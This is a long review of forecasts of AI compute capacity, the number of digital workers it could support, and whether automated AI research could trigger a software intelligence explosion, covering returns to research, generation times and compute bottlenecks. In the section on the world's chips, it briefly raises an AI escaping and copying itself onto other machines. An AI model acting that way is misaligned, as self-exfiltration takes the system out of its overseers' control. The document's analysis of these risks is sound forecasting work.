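Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. At the end of 2025, there were 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips, and they made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that each request produces 1,000 tokens of output.

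For each request, the chips first process the input, which is limited mainly by how fast they can do arithmetic. As they do this, they store intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to process the input again for every new token. They then generate the answer one token at a time. This is limited mainly by memory speed, because each step requires fetching the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, and the user's cache.

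Users on the same rack of chips can share one fetch of the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. With 8,000 tokens of input, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes per user. In Epoch AI's simplified model, adding users to a rack of 72 chips increases its total output up to about 870 users with 8,000 tokens of input each, or about 130 users with 25,000 tokens each. Epoch AI checked the model against 111 real test runs and cut its estimate for one type of rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

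Multiplying Epoch AI's totals by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and dividing by 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, gives a count of digital workers:

| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 0.8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 216 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
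| 128,000 | 500 million | 5.4 million | 54 million |

Going from the shortest context to the longest cuts the number of workers by a factor of 40. The RE-Bench agents read 58 tokens for every token they wrote, which puts them between the table's last two rows. The short-context row suits a chatbot answering brief questions better than an agent doing a day's research.

Epoch AI treats each request as new, which may overstate how much compute agents need. An agent that keeps its cache between steps doesn't have to process its earlier work again. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) instead assumes that processing new input takes roughly no compute. It still estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, each writing 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. If they all worked at once, they would produce 680 million tokens a second,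 which is close to Epoch AI's figure for long contexts.

Companies' current use gives a rough check on the number of tokens in a working day. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures fall between 0.8 and 8 million, although these people still do part of their work themselves.

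The table leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. If those chips could run the model equally well for their speed, every count would be two and a half times as high. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year for a model of fixed size. With both adjustments, the counts for the end of 2026 are about 46 to 460 million workers with the longest context. With the middle one, they are about 550 million to 5.5 billion, and the upper end is larger than the world's human workforce.

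These figures are for Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses it is a much larger model. If a human-level AI needed ten times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6, the counts would fall to about a tenth.

Better software could make up for this. *Compute as People* calculates that if running costs fell at least tenfold each year, the available compute would go from enough to automate about 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025 to enough for all of them in 2027.

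### The developer's chips or the world's?

A world total is useful only if human-level AI would run on most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, image and video models, biology and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

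All the world's chips could therefore run about seven to ten times as many AIs as OpenAI's chips could. The gap is wider if OpenAI keeps using more than half of its chips for training and experiments, as it did in 2025. If it stopped that work, it could run more than twice as many copies on the same chips.

The main argument for counting the world's chips is economic. A company with an AI that can do any remote job could turn rented computing time directly into paid work, so it could outbid almost any other customer for that time and spend the income on renting more chips. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, and a cloud provider's chips would end up running human-level AI whichever company won. The AI could also spread without the developer's consent. Someone might steal it and post it online, rivals might build their own, or it might escape and copy itself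 onto other machines.

Those who count only the developer's chips reply that the developer would need time to get access to others. Other companies have already reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long contracts. Customers would also need time to decide to buy the AI's work, so the developer would not have unlimited money at once. If a government built the AI or took control of it, the government might keep it secret by running it only on its own computers.

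Cloud providers own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer that wanted much of this compute would need to persuade only a few companies, but those companies could refuse.

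Contracts can change hands when the price is high enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, and part of a second data centre. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. A company with human-level AI would have much more to gain from such deals.

Without that advantage, the change would take years. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles to 40 percent in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

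Spare capacity is also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is between 200 million and 4 billion a second and is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. Most of the overhang is therefore chips already in use. A new AI could take them over without waiting for new ones, but their current users would have to give them up.

The estimate is better based on the developer's own chips for the first weeks or months, and for as long as secrecy lasts, and on the world's chips after that. This choice matters less because the number of tokens per working day is uncertain by a factor of ten, and context length can make a 40-fold difference.

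### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Running each AI faster reduces the total output of a set of chips. A count of digital workers misses this because it treats a thousand AIs at human speed as equal to one AI a thousand times as fast. Dean works through an example with a thousand of his projected 2027 chips. If each chip holds its own copy of the model's parameters and runs 440 AIs at once, the chips run 440,000 AIs at 45 tokens a second each. If each copy is spread over ten chips that together run only ten AIs, the total is 1,000 AIs at 1,350 tokens a second each.

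The AIs in the second arrangement are 30 times as fast as those in the first, but together they produce only a fifteenth as much text. Each fetch of the parameters serves ten AIs instead of 440.

A company might still choose speed, because some work has to happen in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to teams of AI agents. If *p* is the share of a job that can be divided among *N* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

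1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

When nine tenths of a job can be divided, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it ten times as fast. Faster AIs also speed up the thinking in the remaining tenth. The paper connects this limit on adding workers to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project sharply increases the time they spend communicating.

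Copies can also waste effort by doing the same work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), teams of AI agents wrote research papers on how to improve a model's accuracy on maths problems. One team wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2 percent, while three teams working in parallel wrote 120 and reached 79.8 percent. The three teams reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but they sometimes tested similar ideas before they could see each other's results. The experiment was small, and better coordination might avoid some of this waste.

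Economists who model research often include such losses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research output rises with the number of researchers to the power of three quarters. Doubling the number of researchers then raises output by 68 percent, and a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much. A growing AI workforce may also run out of easily divided work, so each additional copy would help less.

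Even a very large number of AI copies may not substitute for a more capable AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

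He distinguishes AI's efficiency, the amount of research it can do per unit of compute on tasks it has mastered, from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like adding more copies of the AI, which does not help with choosing promising experiments if no copy can do that. Greater capability lets AI do more tasks but does not add workers, so the same compute has to cover more tasks.

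Developers can sometimes get better work by letting each copy think for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better research when it used more tokens. One setup that made it think longer than its highest standard setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient but cost 53 percent more, so a fixed budget pays for about a third fewer copies. The 95 percent interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

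## How fast could AI improve once it does its own research?

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can use copies of it to improve the software they run on. Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from more or faster chips, including learning algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can start on the next improvement almost at once. New chips take years because someone has to build the factories and data centres first. Many analyses therefore hold the number of chips fixed and examine how far software alone could go. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the extreme case of such software-only progress a software intelligence explosion.

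Human researchers already improve AI software quickly. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long it takes to halve the compute needed for the same result. The estimates were 16 months for training image classifiers, 4 months for programs that play Go, and about 8 months for training language models, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability has halved roughly every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both training and running. Automated researchers might shorten these times with every round of improvement, or good ideas might become scarce faster than the workforce grows.

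### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues describe progress with an equation that economists use for research in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the fraction by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve.

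A developer with only human researchers has to keep hiring to keep software growing at a steady rate. *E*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β, so software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. Economists can estimate it by comparing how many times a field's software has doubled with how many times its research workforce has.

With full automation, the labour no longer comes from hiring. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour is proportional to software quality. Replacing *E* with *kA*, where *k* is a constant, gives

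growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, software goes on doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fades even though AI is doing all the research.

The step from *E* to *kA* is simple arithmetic when better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI. When it makes AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in capability is equivalent to adding a proportional number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. Their equation also leaves out the chips and data that research needs.

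Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for d*A*/d*t* under full automation. This exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. The published estimates of returns to research effort are all estimates of the ratio.

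### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software is already improving. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total of

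4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software is about 500 times as good as at the start, and what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

The time this takes is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took 8 months, the figure Eth and Davidson report for training language models, the total would be about 30 months. The example is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace, and putting millions of automated researchers to work would probably raise that pace immediately.

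The value of λ also matters. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles. If λ were 0.6 and *r* were unchanged, each doubling would take about 89 percent as long as the last, and progress would take about three years to become ten times faster.

In the example, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, but don't know how much progress would come first.

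### How well is *r* known?

The example uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of *r* for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

Chan and colleagues expect one error to make these estimates too high. Researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of their best ideas, such as the transformer, bring large gains only on large clusters. Some of the progress attributed to research labour may therefore have come from the additional chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, *r* would be lower.

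Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most cover only the first and largest stage of training and leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning or better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, which undervalues capability if no number of ordinary researchers can replace an outstanding one.

The way labour was measured could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. A narrow definition of the field misses researchers elsewhere whose ideas contributed, while a broad one includes people who didn't contribute. The error affects *r* if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Also, *r* is based on the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the efficiency of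 running them.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden try to correct for several of these problems one at a time:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and better tools improve models after training | 4 |
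| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger clusters to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

They use a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 percent. The middle of the range is close to the starting estimate only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. For the first adjustment, they combined small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, with studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. When they counted only reductions in running costs, not gains in capability, they got an *r* between 1 and 2. The evidence favours acceleration, but a modest mistake in one adjustment could reverse that conclusion.

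### Generation time

The feedback equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into the research immediately. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, and months when it improves the training of its successor. Developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

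Ord shows that these steps change the most extreme predictions. In the continuous equation, any *r* that stays above 1 sends software quality to infinity by a particular date. But if every generation takes at least a week, for example, only a limited number of generations can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so software quality stays finite.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes 3 million at the next step. The continuous version of this rule has a vertical asymptote, but the stepwise version does not. Economic models of AI research usually treat faster-than-exponential growth and a vertical asymptote as the same thing, because in their equation neither occurs without the other. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without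 an asymptote is the normal result when the loop takes time to complete.

He proves that an asymptote occurs only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If the times shrink slightly faster than that, even small and diminishing gains can produce an asymptote.

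In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Since the researchers run on those computers, they need only one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after. If this continues, the computers' speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Making faster chips takes time even when the design is ready, and so does training a model.

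The 17-month example runs into this problem at its third doubling, which takes 2.6 months, while a frontier training run can last three months or more. Suppose instead that every successor takes exactly three months, that the AI doing the research doesn't improve in between, and that the first three months go at today's pace. With the same λ and β, software would be about 80 times as good after 18 months. It would be 16 times as good at today's pace with no feedback, and about 1,900 times as good under the continuous equation, because by then the equation is only a month from its asymptote.

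Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an already trained model, or by using some of their software gains to speed up training. Davidson and Houlden tested the second idea by assuming that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software quality. This assumption changed their forecasts by no more than two percentage points. But their calculation sets no minimum training time, and Ord expects such a minimum to end the acceleration.

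Ord describes an explosion in several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until software approaches its limits and levels off. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, developers would still make a decade of progress every year.

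### What the forecasts depend on

In a 2023 report, Davidson modelled chips, spending and software together, starting from the point when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. With the settings he chose, the model's date for human-level AI was about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, using newer data on compute and algorithms in the same model moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The report is less useful for the period after AI research is fully automated, which Davidson didn't claim to model well.

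Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast covers that later period. They assume that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. They also assume that the number of chips then stays fixed. They measure the results in years of progress at the recent rate, and assume that chips and software have contributed equally to that progress. Since only software improves in their model, three years of progress requires as much software improvement as used to take six years.

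They give a probability of about 60 percent that at least three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about 20 percent that at least ten years will. For the same amounts of progress in only four months, they give about 40 and 10 percent. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT's original model from o3, which was trained to reason through hard problems.

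A large part of this speed comes from the first jump in labour. Davidson and Houlden expect 900 times as much labour to make software progress only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and must share chips for experiments. Their equation gives about 15, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. In a survey of five AI researchers, direct answers implied a factor of 10, while adding up separate sources of improvement implied 28. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

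After the jump, feedback adds little acceleration in their middle case. With *r* at 1.2 and their allowance for duplicated work and limited experiments, the second doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the first. They also assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. From then on, progress slows. In contrast, Chan and colleagues' example has no jump at the start, and all of the acceleration comes from feedback.

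AI could make ten years of progress in one only if software can improve far enough. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then bring a gain of 100 to a million times. They guess that software could improve by a further 10,000 to 10 billion times through better data, learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints, and copies that share what they learn directly. Together, these gains would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork, and the total is far larger than any efficiency gain that AI researchers have measured. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that explosive progress would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

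The AI Futures Project's model gives most weight to research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips for them. With better taste, it learns more from each experiment. The project therefore uses the model to test whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

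In the project's middle case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent of simulations, they speed up at least as quickly as in the project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, where each took about 70 percent as long as the last. Takeoff can still be quick when taste alone is not enough to make the doublings faster, because this model lets the developer's compute keep growing.

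With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. For his own forecast, he used his judgement to raise these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

In its latest update, the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland now expects research taste to improve more quickly, which would speed takeoff up, because preliminary tests suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 was already as good as human experts at research problems whose answers can be checked. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, worried about delays that no model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations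 he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and an AI that equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with 8 parameters instead of 33. He assumes that AI never quite automates all research and that people have to do whatever is left. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, and does them much faster than people, Amdahl's law applies again and research labour speeds up by a factor of

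1 / (1 − *f*).

Automating 99 percent of research tasks makes labour a hundred times as fast, but labour is only one input to progress, so overall progress speeds up by less than that.

Kwa's model can't produce a software intelligence explosion, because it leaves out full automation and superhuman research taste. Its median forecast still has AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, and AI software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Compute contributes a lot to these gains, since Kwa assumes it grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. A very large speed-up over several years therefore doesn't require *r* to be above 1, but one within months would require something Kwa left out. He notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than his model predicts.

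The broad agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume much the same relationship between labour, compute and the difficulty of finding ideas. Kwa also based his model on the AI Futures Project's. Economists have tested that relationship mainly in fields that grow by a few percent a year, and the forecasts will all be wrong if it fails when research labour grows a thousandfold.

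### What the developers have measured

AI companies released a lot of data in 2026 on how much of their research and coding is done by AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). According to a later Anthropic report cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

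OpenAI has said it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

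These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. An engineer who produces eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as productive, since some of the code may be longer than necessary or serve projects nobody would have bothered with before. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of about four on average. Seven months earlier, a group of heavy users had estimated a factor of 1.25. METR's study of programmers found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project weighed these results and settled on a factor of two.

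Coding is also only part of research, and labour is only one input to progress. If the 26 percent of work that Anthropic's AI completes used to take 26 percent of its researchers' time, then by Kwa's formula their labour is now 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as productive. Under his assumptions about how much labour and compute each contribute, AI progress would be only 3 to 11 percent faster. Even if all research labour became four times as productive, progress would speed up by only 14 to 62 percent. The estimate of 3 to 11 percent leaves out the help people get from AI on tasks they still do themselves, so the true effect is probably larger, but much smaller than one would guess from the amount of code.

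A single increase in productivity also speeds up progress only temporarily. If research labour doubles once and then stays at the new level, software improves faster for a while, but new ideas become harder to find sooner, and the growth rate falls back towards what it would have been. Progress stays faster only if labour keeps growing faster. The AI Futures Project found that its *AI 2027* model had missed this effect, because it assumed that doubling researchers' productivity would permanently double the pace of progress. The project corrected the mistake and lowered its estimates of how much early AI systems help, which together moved its forecast date for full automation of coding about two years later.

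Critics have questioned the evidence and the motives for publishing it. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. METR notes, in a comment on a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, that some people use the term for any case where AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that needs no human help. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by the first definition, but that is little evidence of whether progress will accelerate.

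The economists ask instead when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or training compute. Chan and colleagues, who cite the economists' paper, think that AI has not reached this point but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR is most uncertain about how much an increase in AI's capability helps researchers find better algorithms faster. Its researchers don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

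Better data could narrow this uncertainty. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, which would allow a more direct estimate of *r*. They also suggest tracking the efficiency of algorithms, a measure of progress itself. Ord would also track generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If a company's models improved by the usual amount every month instead of every few months, that would show an acceleration that counts of code or completed tasks cannot establish.

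## Would limited chips, or the time experiments take, stop that acceleration?

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work. To find out whether a new learning method is better, they usually train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. These experiments need chips and take time. If a developer suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to test their ideas.

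Epoch AI's estimates for October 2025 imply that OpenAI had about 620,000 H100-equivalents that weren't running finished models. That is about 300 chips each for 2,000 people, but less than a tenth of a chip each for the 7 million AI workers that Epoch AI thought OpenAI could run.

Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into developing AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and the other 10 percent for the final training runs of its models. Whitfill, a co-author of that paper, cites a news report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute that year and $700 million on salaries.

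### Substituting thought for chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding only one of them eventually stops helping, as when a restaurant with a single oven keeps hiring cooks.

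A standard formula for research output is

output = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and the halves give them equal weight. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Then, if *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and output can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). For example, a σ of 0.83 gives a ρ of −0.2, so the ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times the starting output.

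| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The rows differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times the labour. Early gains from AI assistance are therefore very weak evidence of whether there is a ceiling.

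Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7 in US manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that if the same value applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers using today's chips could improve AI software only about six times as fast as people do now. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

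### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They first worked out when software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, it can accelerate as long as *r*, the returns to research effort, is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without any help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

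They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how strongly companies shifted from people to chips. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute substitute for each other very well.

Their other estimate assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments each company could run at close to full scale, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Using this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A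 negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Better algorithms alone don't solve this problem. They let a company train a given model with less compute, but the company then uses the compute it saves to train a better model, so a full-scale experiment takes as much compute as before. AI researchers can get around the limit by learning from smaller experiments. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, they can run a thousand times as many. But a one-time gain doesn't remove the limit, so they would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

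The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine to one for OpenAI's ratio. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

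The finding of easy substitution is also less robust than it appears. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so the formula above gives a ceiling of about 325. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it changed the result completely. Their estimates for full-scale experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks.

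σ may also change as research changes. Whitfill suggests that it could start above 1 and later fall below it, so that progress accelerates for a while and then fizzles out.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from other industries. He points out that those estimates come from cases where labour per unit of capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust estimates from manufacturing, but it is also a reason to distrust any other value of σ, including his own.

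He also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks, while an industry would take decades. However, they may need experiments to find out which research methods work best, and those experiments would use the same scarce chips.

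Studies of other industries measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. With a σ of 0.71, even unlimited superintelligence could speed up progress by at most 5.7 times if the company had no more chips than before. If the median guess is right under the same limit on chips, σ must be higher than 0.71 for AI research, because making every researcher as good as the best human would already exceed that maximum.

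Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is less than tenfold. He argues that researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the code more efficient. They could also run much smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in washing-machine manufacturing. And progress would need only one route that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better data or better tools for existing models. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low.

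His main reply to the argument about full-scale experiments is that algorithms have kept improving without slowing down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is evidence against the idea that full-scale experiments are indispensable. But even the small experiments grew enormously over those years, and they would stop growing if the supply of chips were fixed.

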